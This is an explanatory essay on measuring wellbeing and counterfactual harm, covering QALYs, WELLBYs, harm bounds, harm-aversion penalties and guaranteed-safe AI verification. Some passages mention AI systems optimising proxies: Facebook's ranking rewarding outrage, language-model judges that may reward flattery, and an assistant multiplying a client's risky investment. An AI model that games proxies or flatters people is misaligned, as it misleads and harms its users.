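Suppose the violinist takes the drug for five years. He is in less pain, so his health weight rises from 0.70 to 0.78. His life satisfaction falls from 6.5 to 6.0 because his mood is duller and he no longer spends his evenings with the quartet. The numbers are invented, and we assume both scores would have stayed the same without the drug.

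| | Without the drug | With the drug | Change over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health weight | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 QALYs gained |
| Life satisfaction | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 WELLBYs lost |

By the first score the drug benefits him, and by the second it harms him. (In a government appraisal, officials would also discount later years by 1.5% a year, which would shrink both totals by about 3%.)

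Converting one score into the other to see which change is larger counts his relief from pain twice. He was already in less pain when he rated his life at 6.0, so if the rating reflects everything that matters to him, it already includes the relief. The result also depends on whether the changes are compared in WELLBYs or in money. At the Treasury's rate of 7 points to a QALY, the health gain is worth 2.8 WELLBYs, which is more than the 2.5 he lost. In money, the gain is worth about £28,000 and the loss £32,500, so the loss is larger. The order changes because the Treasury derived the 7 points from its lower estimate of a WELLBY's value but recommends using the midpoint.

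The two scores differ because they cover different things. The EQ-5D has no question about concentration. Giving up the violin could count under "usual activities", which include leisure, but a man who stopped playing three years ago may no longer consider it a usual activity and so may report no problems. When he rates his life satisfaction, he can consider anything, including things unrelated to the drug, such as his daughter's divorce. The rating therefore reflects more of his life but is worse evidence of what the drug did.

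A drop of half a point in life satisfaction can reflect a serious harm. HM Treasury's guidance describes research for a water company in which sewage flooding inside a home lowered the residents' life satisfaction by about that much. HM Treasury also warns that life satisfaction scores are unlikely to reflect slight improvements in road safety, or a trip to the cinema unless the survey comes very soon afterwards. A harm check that relied on these scores would therefore miss a small risk of a terrible injury until the injury happened.

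A hedonist might prefer two other questions from the same official survey, about how happy and how anxious people felt yesterday. The Treasury does not recommend a way to convert those answers into money.

### Patients, the public and disability

NICE requires weights from a representative sample of the British public. The usual defence is that the public pays for the health service and anyone may need it, and that a single set of weights allows all illnesses to be compared on the same scale. But most people who value a condition in these interviews have never had it.

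People who live with a condition tend to rate it as less bad than outsiders do. In *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 people with serious and lasting disabilities, and 54% described their quality of life as good or excellent. The difference may arise because outsiders think only about what a wheelchair user can't do and forget the rest of her day, or because she has found new things to enjoy. In both cases, her rating is the correct one. But she might instead be using "good" to mean good for someone in her position, in which case her answer could conceal a loss.

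*Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being* (Lucas, 2007) used surveys that had followed people in Germany and Britain for years. Participants' life satisfaction fell when they became disabled, and on average it recovered little afterwards. This is compatible with Albrecht and Devlieger's result, because a life can be good and still be less satisfying than it was before the disability.

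It might seem that using patients' own weights would be kinder to disabled people. Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.6 and people who have it give it 0.8:

| What happens | With the public's weight | With the patients' weight |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor saves the life of someone with the condition, who lives 10 more years with it | 6 QALYs gained | 8 QALYs gained |
| A doctor cures someone of it for 10 years | 4 QALYs gained | 2 QALYs gained |
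| A careless driver causes it for 10 years | 4 QALYs lost | 2 QALYs lost |

Disability campaigners object to the first row because saving a healthy person for ten years counts for more, at 10 QALYs. Since 2010, American law has barred Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using such measures as a threshold for coverage. Using the patients' weight reduces this unfairness, but it also halves the calculated benefit of a cure and the calculated harm done by the driver. Every choice of weight involves this trade-off as long as one number has to express both how good life with the condition is and how much better life would be without it. One way to avoid the trade-off is to stop using the number for the first purpose and count every year of life saved equally.

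Something similar has just happened in Britain. NICE's old weights came from interviews in the early 1990s. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* reports that the new system gives nearly every state of health a higher weight, with the largest increases for the most severe states. Extra years of life in poor health therefore count for more, and improvements in health count for less. On average, the QALYs from cancer treatments that extend life rose by 12.5%, while those from non-cancer treatments that only improve quality of life fell by 37.5%. NICE reports that the cost per QALY rose by a median of 59% for the second group, which includes drugs for migraine and psoriasis. It accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the drug industry's trade association, reports that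 NICE confirmed the change in August 2026.

If the violinist's gain fell by the same 37.5%, it would drop from 0.4 QALYs to 0.25. If the drug costs £8,000 over the five years, the price of a QALY would rise from £20,000 to £32,000, and the health service might refuse to pay, although the drug would relieve his pain exactly as much as before. NICE has good reasons to prefer the new weights, since the interviews are more recent and independent experts checked them. But a QALY still measures what a particular group of people said about health in a particular year.

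### Whether ratings can support averages

WELLBYs make sense only if the steps on the life-satisfaction scale are equal. The Treasury assumes that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same for everybody. But someone who answers 8 has told us only that they are more satisfied than they would be at 7. The scale may be ordinal, in which case averages of the answers are meaningless.

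Unequal steps between scores could matter even when all the scores come from one man. The violinist can't answer 6.5, so his score before the drug must be an average of several answers. If he answered 6 half the time and 7 the other half, and always answers 6 on the drug, then he is worse off on the drug whatever the size of the steps. But suppose he answered 3 half the time and 10 the other half, which also averages 6.5. If going from 3 to 6 improves his life more than going from 6 to 10, a steady 6 is better for him than the swings, and the drug has helped him even though his average score fell.

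Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, turn this into a general objection. They assume that each person has an exact level of happiness, which the survey sorts into a few broad bands. In the usual statistical model, the levels within each group follow a bell curve. If one group's curve is wider than the other's, stretching the scale in some way that keeps all the levels in order will always reverse which group is happier on average. Two groups' curves almost never have exactly the same width. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known findings about happiness and showed that they could reverse all of them.

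One reply is that reversals are possible but not necessarily likely. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) argue in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?* that most reversals would require people to use the scale very unevenly. For example, the gap between 9 and 10 might have to be many times the gap between 5 and 6. They also argue that the evidence suggests people use the scale fairly evenly.

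A second reply is that people's ratings predict what they later do. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), Kaiser and Oswald used surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia. Those who gave lower ratings to their jobs, partners, homes or health were more likely to quit the job, leave the partner, move house or go into hospital later. A single rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts about the person. The relationship was close to a straight line, so each step down the scale went with a similar increase in the chance of leaving.

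Their results make it very hard to believe that the ratings are noise, but are weaker evidence that the steps between them are equal. A straight line between ratings and quitting shows equal steps in wellbeing only if the chance of quitting also rises in proportion to how bad the job is for the person. It might not, because people put up with moderate misery for years and then leave suddenly. Still, anyone who rejects the averages needs a reason to think that people space the numbers strangely. Bond and Lang prove that people could, but give little evidence that they do. For the violinist, the safest course is to look at the individual answers, because the objection doesn't apply if they are all lower on the drug.

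Comparing ratings from different people is riskier. One woman may rate her life a 6 when her sister would rate the same life an 8. Comparing a person only with herself avoids this problem, unless she starts to use the scale differently, as the violinist might after meeting patients in much worse pain.

### Using the public's weights for one patient

Even if the public's weights are right on average, they may be wrong for the violinist. Suppose an interviewer asked him the time trade-off question and included the violin in the description of each life. He might say that ten years of his life without the drug are worth 7.5 healthy years, and ten years on the drug are worth 7. His own weights would then be 0.75 and 0.70, and over five years on the drug he would lose 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 QALYs, whereas he gained 0.4 under the public's weights.

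Some of that difference arises because the EQ-5D doesn't cover the violin, but people also disagree about the states it does cover. The public's weights put the worst state well below death, while some people think no state on the questionnaire is worse than being dead. *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (2024) used an online survey to construct a personal set of weights for each of 874 people, which suggests that a clinic could do the same for its patients. The clinic would then be relying on each patient's stated preferences and would face all the difficulties of using them.

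Defenders of the QALY can fairly answer that it wasn't designed to judge harm to one person. NICE uses it to decide whether to fund a drug for thousands of patients, and people who mind pain more than average will roughly balance those who mind it less. The UK government similarly warns that its money values for QALYs and for preventing deaths are averages and aren't intended for emergencies or rescues. NICE also multiplies the QALYs from some treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. The multipliers reflect a view about who should have priority, not a greater improvement in the patients' health. A harm check for one person should leave them out and treat the remaining number as a first guess, to be corrected by talking to the patient.

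### Technology that aims at wellbeing

In 2020 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 7010, a recommended practice that uses scores like these to assess how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human wellbeing. Developers work out whom their product affects, choose indicators from twelve areas, collect data on them, revise the product and repeat the process. The areas include life satisfaction, emotions, health, work, community and the environment. IEEE 7010 has no total score or pass mark, and developers judge the results themselves.

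IEEE 7010 uses data from people as well as from the product, so a company that followed it could discover that its users were getting lonelier. Without a comparison group, the company could not tell whether its product was the cause, just as the therapists who saw their debriefed patients recover could not tell whether debriefing had helped. The standard describes a procedure, so its existence is not evidence that anyone has benefited.

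Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that each user sees, have used surveys on a far larger scale. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) describes how YouTube began to use measures of viewers' satisfaction around 2015, because time spent watching didn't show whether people were glad they had watched. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings. The ratings come from real users, but each covers only a single video, so someone can rate every video highly even if watching them all kept him up until three in the morning.

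Facebook announced in January 2018 that it would favour posts likely to lead to "meaningful social interactions". It drew on research about wellbeing and on surveys of what users found meaningful, and it expected people to spend less time on the site. But to rank billions of posts, it needed something it could count, so it gave a lot of weight to comments and reshares. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents in which Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage, because angry posts attract many comments. This is another example of Goodhart's law. Comments may have been a reasonable sign of a meaningful exchange until publishers and political parties learned that they could get more readers by provoking comments.

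Neither company's measure shows whether users' lives went better. The randomised study in which people gave up Facebook did measure their wellbeing, but it compared using Facebook with not using it, so it isn't evidence about which way of ranking posts is better for people.

Tests of language models are even further removed from users' lives. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores models out of 100 on seven dimensions: a person's health, finances, relationships, happiness, moral character, sense of purpose, and religious or spiritual life.

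The researchers put 1,229 questions to 28 models and used other language models to judge answers to the questions that had no single correct reply. They combined each model's scores on the seven dimensions with a geometric mean, which pulls the total down if a model does badly on any one of them. The best model scored 72 overall, and none reached the pass mark of 90 on every dimension. They chose 90 because they thought a lower mark, such as 80, might overstate how well a model can support people. But they did not derive either number from what happens to people who use the models.

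No users took part in the test, so it can show only that the judges approve of a model's answers, not that the answers help anyone flourish. OpenAI's grading of ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations has the same weakness, although human clinicians did some of that grading. A language model used as a judge may also share the faults of the model it grades. If both learned from people who like praise, the judge may give high marks to flattery.

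The seven dimensions are also an objective list, and people disagree about what belongs on it. An atheist may not think a chatbot serves her better because it scores well on faith, and a believer may find that dimension too vague. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) measures AI by the standards of one religion, which makes it clearer whose idea of a good life is being applied. The same answer could pass one test and fail the other, and collecting more data about the model would not settle which test was right.

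In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have concentrated on preventing harm, and that most existing tests check for failures such as falsehoods, bias and toxic language. They want models that actively help people to flourish. But they accept that what makes a good life varies with culture and circumstances, and warn that a model with hidden values could push everyone towards the same few goals. They therefore propose that users and communities choose what the model helps them towards. Some people might ask it to hold them to their long-term plans, and others might want it just to follow instructions.

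The paper sets out a research programme but reports no test of whether it works. Its standard, promoting the user's flourishing, is also more demanding than avoiding harm. A chatbot that answers a question about train times and does nothing for the user's sense of purpose has failed to promote her flourishing, but it hasn't harmed her. The exception is when she was entitled to expect more, as she might be from a companion app that promised to make her less lonely.

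A company could test whether models that score well on such a test are better for users by randomly giving some people a high-scoring model and others a low-scoring one, then asking about their life satisfaction six months later. The trial of 981 chatbot users came closest to this, but it lasted only four weeks and compared voices and topics. Answers to the life-satisfaction question typically differ between people by about 2 points, so the company would need roughly 6,400 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 points. That is a large trial by medical standards, but small for a service with 800 million users. If such a service lowered its users' satisfaction by an average of 0.1 points, hardly any of them would be able to tell, but the total loss would be 80 million WELLBYs a year.

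## Estimating who is harmed and weighing harm against benefit

Suppose the company ran its trial and found that one chatbot lowered users' life satisfaction by an average of 0.1 points compared with another. It still wouldn't know how many people the chatbot had harmed. Every user might have lost a tenth of a point, or 2% of them might have lost about 5 points each, a disaster for them, while everyone else was unaffected. The trial's results could be the same in both cases.

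This is because each person used only one of the chatbots. To count the people who are worse off, researchers would need both potential outcomes for each person, but they can observe only one. More participants would make the average more precise but wouldn't solve this problem. Someone with a lasting condition can sometimes compare two options by alternating between them, though this doesn't work when the outcome is death. The violinist could take a short-acting painkiller in some weeks and go without it in others, as long as nothing carries over from one week to the next.

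### How many people a treatment could have harmed

Take again the disease that kills half of untreated patients, and a treatment with which 80% survive. The *fraction negatively affected* is the share of people who would be worse off with the treatment than without it. Here, that means people who would survive untreated but die if treated. They are all among the 20% who die with the treatment, so they can't make up more than 20% of patients. There may be none of them, because everyone who would survive untreated might also survive with the treatment. The trial is compatible with both extremes and everything in between:

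| | Nobody harmed | 10% harmed | 20% harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Survive only if treated | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Survive only if untreated | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Die either way | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The 0% and 10% columns show the two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example. A doctor who sees only the survival rates can't tell which treatment kills people who would have lived. She might find out from how patients die, if deaths from an allergic reaction look different from deaths from the disease.

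In general, if a share p₀ of people do well without the treatment and a share p₁ do well with it, then

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The share who benefit always exceeds the share harmed by p₁ − p₀, so in this example it lies between 30% and 50%. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) interprets these bounds without referring to counterfactual harm, as limits on how much better a perfect doctor, who always knew whom to leave untreated, could do than a doctor who treated everybody. Here, the perfect doctor could raise survival from 80% to at most 100%.

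The range can be very wide even when a trial finds almost no difference. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial of pembrolizumab for lung cancer. Severe adverse events occurred in 67.2% of patients who took it with chemotherapy and 65.8% of those who had chemotherapy with a placebo. Ignoring sampling error, the share of patients who had a severe event only because they took pembrolizumab could be anything from 1.4% to 34.2%.

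Researchers can narrow the range if they know more about each patient. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calculates the bounds separately for people with the same recorded characteristics and then averages them. Suppose survival depends on age like this:

| | Survive untreated | Survive treated | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger half | 90% | 80% | 10% to 20% |
| Older half | 10% | 80% | 0% to 10% |
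| Everyone | 50% | 80% | 5% to 15% |

Without the patients' ages, we could only say that the treatment kills between 0% and 20% of patients who would otherwise have lived. The ages show that it kills at least 5%, even though it raises average survival by 30 percentage points.

Kallus proves that the range shrinks to a single number only when, within each group of similar people, everyone would have the same outcome under at least one of the options. A snakebite that always kills without an antidote meets this condition, so the antidote cannot kill anyone who would have lived without it.

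Based on the table, doctors could treat only older patients, which would raise overall survival to 85%. Kallus shows that if every group gets the option that is better for it on average, the data can never rule out that every person is getting their best option, but the data usually can't confirm it either. Here, up to 10% of patients might do better with the option they didn't get.

Trials usually reveal even less about how many people were harmed when outcomes have many levels. The smallest share of users the chatbot could have harmed is found at the life-satisfaction score where the two groups differ most in the share of people at or below it. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the chatbot lowers the average by 0.1 points, the shares differ by about 2 percentage points at that score. At least about 2% of users must therefore have dropped to that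 score or below because of the chatbot, but the share harmed could be as high as 100%.

Sawant and Stensrud doubt that personal characteristics help much with such outcomes. Some researchers get narrower ranges by assuming that people who do well under one option also tend to do well under the other. This assumption is plausible for many illnesses, since healthier people often do better whatever their doctor prescribes, but no trial can test it.

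### Harm through different pathways

A drug can affect someone both directly and by changing something else, such as their blood pressure. Yan and colleagues count these effects separately. To find the *direct* harm, they ask whether the drug would leave a person worse off if their blood pressure stayed as it would have been without the drug. To find the *indirect* harm, they ask whether the change in blood pressure then makes the person worse off. They give an abstract example in which nobody is worse off overall, which might look like this for the drug:

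| | Without the drug | On the drug, with blood pressure unchanged | On the drug, with blood pressure changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the patients | Well | Ill | Well |
| The other half | Ill | Well | Ill |

The direct pathway harms half of the patients and the indirect pathway harms the other half. But every patient does exactly as well with the drug as without it, so the fraction negatively affected is zero.

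It would be misleading to tell these patients that the drug harms all of them. But the split could help their doctors, because the patients who are ill on the drug would be well if a second medicine kept their blood pressure from changing. Nobody can observe the middle column, since patients who take the drug also get its effect on blood pressure. Yan and colleagues therefore give only bounds, and even these assume that no unrecorded factor affects both blood pressure and health. Randomly assigning the drug doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't randomly assign blood pressure.

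### Giving harm extra weight

Many people think it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient than to fail to save one. Richens and colleagues build this into the utility function by subtracting a penalty:

penalised utility = utility − λ × harm

Harm counts 1 + λ times as much as benefit, where λ is the *harm aversion*, so the two count equally when λ is 0 and harm counts twice as much when λ is 1. In the two-treatment example, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. A doctor with any harm aversion above zero would therefore choose treatment 1.

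The violinist's drug had an expected benefit of 1.4 and an expected harm of 0.6 compared with no treatment. With λ = 1, the result is 1.4 − 2 × 0.6 = +0.2, and his doctor would prescribe it. With λ = 2, it is 1.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.4, and she would not.

A more familiar way to be careful is to avoid outcomes that vary a lot. Richens and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100, so she could lose money. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and give her back $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return for certain.

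An assistant that maximised Alice's expected return would multiply her investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. One that penalised variation would change the size of the investment or cancel it, but would never make the clever trade, because the trade leaves the variation in her return unchanged. An assistant that penalised harm compared with leaving the investment alone would ignore that variation, since Alice would have faced it anyway. With these numbers, it would make the trade if λ were above about 12 and multiply the investment by 20 if λ were lower, so a mild penalty would not protect Alice.

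### Scores that depend only on outcomes

Most AI systems learn to maximise a score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and its outcome. Richens and colleagues argue that no such score can reliably prevent harm. They call an action *strictly harmful* if an alternative has at least as high an expected utility and does less expected harm. A system that maximises penalised utility never takes such an action, because the alternative would score higher. But they prove that, for any score that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, some change in the environment will give a strictly harmful action the top score, even if the system retrains in the new environment.

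Suppose a hospital's software learns from doctors' ratings. The doctors know that treatment 2 can kill patients who would have lived, so they rate a death on treatment 2 as worse than a death on treatment 1. The software learns to recommend treatment 1. Then the manufacturers change the formulas, and the two treatments swap properties. Treatment 1 now cures 80% of patients and kills the rest, while treatment 2 is harmless. Survival is still 80% on both, so the new survival data can't be used to tell them apart. If the software keeps the old scores for deaths, it will go on recommending treatment 1.

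The theorem assumes that outcomes matter enough to the person that, for each pair of actions it covers, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated would violate this assumption. Richens and colleagues also assume that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. These assumptions are mild, but the theorem establishes only that some harmful change exists, not that such a change is likely.

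Under the theorem, a score also counts as harmful if a strictly harmful action only ties for first place. When a system maximises the person's own expected utility, such an action can come first only by tying, because any alternative with a higher expected utility would rank above it. The result is therefore more worrying for systems that learn from ratings or other substitutes for utility, where the harmful action can rank above every alternative.

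A larger problem is that penalised utility requires a causal model of what would have happened to the same person otherwise, and trials can't supply all of it. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest calculating an upper bound on the harm. But trials of treatments 1 and 2 would give the same upper bound of 20%, so a doctor who used it would have no reason to prefer the harmless one. Checking an AI system's own model is also difficult. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that an observer can't work out from a system's behaviour alone how much harm it expects its decisions to do.

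### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues applied their penalty to dosing the antipsychotic aripiprazole. A model fitted to data from randomised trials predicted how much a given daily dose would reduce a patient's symptoms. The default action was a dose of zero, and utility was the reduction in symptoms. Without a penalty, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, it fell to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues consider such a large λ appropriate because people expect the benefits of a medical treatment to far outweigh its harms.

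They also measured how much benefit a patient gives up by taking less than the most effective dose. A dose that halved the expected harm was only 0.2% less effective, and one that cut it by 90% was 2% less effective. This is possible because the last few milligrams before the most effective dose add almost nothing to the average improvement but a lot to the expected harm.

Penalising variation would also lower the dose in this model. But Richens and colleagues show that if untreated patients' symptoms varied a great deal and higher doses made them more stable, a system that penalised variation would choose a dose both less effective and more harmful than the one with the greatest average benefit.

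The study illustrates the method well but is a poor guide to prescribing. "Harm" here means only that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug, so it leaves out side effects such as restlessness. The percentages also depend on the assumption that whatever else affects a patient's symptoms is the same at every dose, and a trial that gives each patient one dose can't test this.

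### Treatments that go round in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud recommend using *average harm* instead of counterfactual harm. Average harm, which statisticians also call interventionist harm, is a fall in expected utility across a group compared with the baseline. A randomised trial can measure average harm because the calculation requires only the average result of each option.

Their main argument is the tuberculosis example, in which doctors who switch treatments whenever at least as many patients gain as lose go round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud rank the six possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects) and at first use the ranks as utilities. They then try two other scales that keep the outcomes in the same order:

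| | Outcomes, with their ranks | Average rank | Average on a scale of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | Average on a scale of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get highly resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get less resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

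Trials can't show exactly how many patients gain from each switch, but the circle holds regardless. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients gain from switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and the same range applies to switching from strong to weak ones. Between 2/3 and 5/6 would do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. When outcomes are scored by rank, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so none of the switches does harm on average.

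The doctors' test counts avoiding nausea as much as avoiding death. Averages don't weigh the two equally, but they depend heavily on the utility scale. Strong antibiotics are the best option on one of the alternative scales and the worst on the other. Sawant and Stensrud point out that a suitable scale could put the three options in any order, so the ranking depends heavily on who chooses the utilities.

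Giving harm extra weight doesn't fix the doctors' test. If they give each patient harmed more than twice the weight of each patient helped, they will refuse both switches. If they give between one and two times the weight, they can't determine from the trials whether to switch.

Richens and colleagues' penalty accounts for the size of gains and losses, but it causes a different problem if doctors use their current treatment as the default. On the scale of ranks, every switch has equal expected benefit and harm, so any extra weight on harm counts against switching. A doctor who started with no treatment would stick with it, while a colleague who started with weak antibiotics would stick with those, even if the two agreed on all the facts and values. They could avoid this by agreeing on one default for every comparison.

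### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, give an example in which putting extra weight on harm leads to absurd advice. Someone has to play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber gun, but may switch to a gun with one bullet in seven chambers. Switching is clearly right, because it cuts the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7.

Now suppose the six-chamber gun is the default and the other is a new treatment. If the spins are independent, there are 42 equally likely combinations. The player would survive with either gun in 30 of them and die with either in 1. Switching would save his life in 6 and kill him in 5. Gelman and Mikhaeil count a life saved as +0.5 and a death caused as −1, giving harm twice the weight of benefit. The expected value of switching is then 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under this weighting the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

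They suggest comparing each person's *chance* of survival under the two options instead of fixed outcomes. Switching raises the player's chance from 5/6 to 6/7, a gain of 1/42. Benefits get half the weight of harms, so this counts as +1/84 and he should switch.

But they don't think the original calculation is always wrong. Suppose an antidote to an otherwise fatal snakebite fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition. A new antidote fails only in the 1/7 who have a different, unrelated condition. The numbers are the same as for the guns, but now the old antidote would save particular people whom the new one would not. Someone who puts extra weight on harm might reasonably keep the old antidote.

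The line between these cases isn't sharp. Gelman and Mikhaeil also imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could arrange to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. The numbers determine in advance who will leave, as genes do in the snakebite example. But the customers don't differ in any way that matters, so it may make sense to treat the decision like the choice between guns.

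Randomness alone doesn't remove the problem. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) describes people who each have some chance of recovering under either option, and still assigns them a probability of harm. By the same reasoning, the player has a 5/42 chance of being someone who would survive the six-chamber gun but die from the other. Averaging each person's outcomes before comparing them does change the advice, because it leaves out the 5 combinations in which switching kills him.

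### Preferences about what would have happened

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the extra weight on harm from both objections. They start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions for rational choices between gambles. People usually apply these conditions to what actually happens, but Koch, Imai and Strzalecki apply them to fuller descriptions that also include what would have happened under every alternative. "He died, but would have lived untreated" is then a different result from "he died, and would have died anyway", so someone can think the first is worse without contradicting herself. The paper proves that preferences over these fuller descriptions can meet all four conditions, including transitivity.

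On this view, the doctors' preferences among the tuberculosis treatments are not circular. Taking strong antibiotics when the alternative was no treatment is a different result from taking them when the alternative was weak antibiotics, so the doctors compare different items each time. This is logically correct, but it is little help to a doctor who has to pick one of the three treatments. Koch and colleagues would have her use a single utility function that covers the outcomes of all three. This always gives a consistent ranking, although the order of two treatments may depend on a third that nobody plans to use.

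They apply the numbers from the roulette example to a judge who must decide whether to release people before trial or demand cash bail, which may keep some of them in jail. If released, 5/6 of them won't commit a new crime before the trial, compared with 6/7 under cash bail. If these outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 6/42 of them and causes the rearrest of another 5/42, who would not have been rearrested if released. A judge who thinks it especially bad for the state to cause such harm might reasonably release them, even though bail leads to fewer rearrests overall.

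Koch and colleagues also criticise the remedy of comparing chances. The original rule covers only people who are certain to live or die, and many formulas match it in those cases but differ for the chances in between. One formula gives the +1/84 that favours switching guns, while another gives the same −1/21 as before. They also show that, for two options, comparing chances in this way generally produces the same decisions as an ordinary utility function that ignores what would have happened. The remedy therefore gets a sensible result for the guns largely by dropping the extra weight on harm.

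Their own approach has a similar limit. They report an earlier proof that a trial can fully determine the expected value of a utility function only if the function adds up separate scores for what happens under each option. Such a function can't give special weight to the combination of dying when treated and surviving when untreated. With two options, it always leads to the same choices as some ordinary utility function. Anyone who wants to give harm extra weight must therefore accept a range of answers or make assumptions that the trial can't test.

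Coherence is also a low standard, because a person can coherently prefer the six-chamber gun. Death is no worse for a patient whose treatment killed him than for one who would have died anyway. Giving harm extra weight seems to reflect a view about the decision-maker's responsibility. A judge or a doctor may have a reason to do so on those grounds, but the man with the gun does not, since he only wants to live.

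### What to report

Researchers who care only about average harm should report the average outcome under each option, broken down by any characteristic that makes a difference, along with the utility scale they used. In the example with two age groups, treating everyone raises survival by 30 points overall but lowers it by 10 points among younger patients. If there are more than two possible outcomes, they should also show whether the ranking changes on other reasonable scales, as it does for tuberculosis. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, whom Koch and colleagues quote, would have researchers report only this, because they think the counterfactual approach "should not be used in practice".

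Researchers who think counterfactual harm matters should also state the default and give the range for the fraction negatively affected, which is 5% to 15% if the default is no treatment. A single figure, such as the midpoint of 10%, would look more precise but rest on an unstated assumption. If they narrowed the range by making assumptions about individual patients, they should give the wider range too.

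Those who put extra weight on harm should report how much weight would change the decision. If treating everyone harms 15% of patients, it benefits 45%, so the benefits outweigh the harms unless harm counts more than three times as much. If it harms only 5%, it benefits 35%, and the limit is seven times. Doctors who give harm twice the weight of benefit can therefore decide without knowing the exact share harmed, but those who give it five times the weight can't decide from the trial alone. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* has a similar example, in which a treatment harms between 0% and 12% of patients but is justified even if harm counts double.

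Researchers who follow Gelman and Mikhaeil and treat the outcome within each age group as chance should report how the treatment changes each group's chance of survival. The treatment lowers that chance from 90% to 80% for younger patients and raises it from 10% to 80% for older ones. If the groups are the same size, the gains outweigh the losses unless harm counts more than seven times as much as benefit. This result matches the most favourable end of the counterfactual range, because it counts a group as harmed only to the extent that its chance of survival falls.

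In this example, the best use of the trial's results is to treat only older patients, whichever view one takes. Overall survival is then 85%, no group's chance of survival falls, and the treatment harms at most 5% of all patients. A younger patient deciding for herself can ignore most of this dispute, because she only needs to know that her chance of survival is 90% without the treatment and 80% with it.

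## What to do when no adequate model exists

That patient can rely on a trial, and hardly anyone disputes that surviving is better for her than dying. People often have to decide with much less to go on. Suppose the violinist's doctor hears of a new painkiller that only a handful of people have taken. She has to decide whether to offer it to him, even though she can't predict how it will affect his concentration and nobody can tell her how much his playing contributes to his wellbeing.

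There are several ways to decide whether an action will harm a person without an adequate model of wellbeing. All of them involve either relying on somebody else for an account of wellbeing or trying to do without one.

### Guarantees that hold within a model

One approach is to prove that an action is safe if certain assumptions are true. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the general form of the "guaranteed safe" proposals that Dickson criticised. Such a system has three parts besides the AI itself:

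- A *world model* is a formal description of how the system's actions change its surroundings, including the people in them.
- A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable.
- A *verifier* is a program that checks the system against the specification within the world model. It produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability that the system will violate the specification.

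Some researchers argue that testing alone can miss serious failures, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theory of structures later helped cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% a decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both very accurate and easy to understand. The model can include everything a person might do rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier then has to show that the specification holds in every case. A doctor could model a violinist's body in the same way. Suppose a score for how well the violinist concentrates on a new drug is 8 − s × dose, where a full dose is 1. Nobody knows s, but chemists are confident that it lies between 0 and 4. The specification is that his score must stay at 6 or above, so that he can play.

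On a full dose, his concentration could fall to 4, so the proof fails. On half a dose, it can't fall below 8 − 4 × 0.5 = 6, so the proof succeeds for every value of s in the range, and nobody needs to know the true value. But he may get less relief than he could have had, because a full dose would have been safe if s is really 1.

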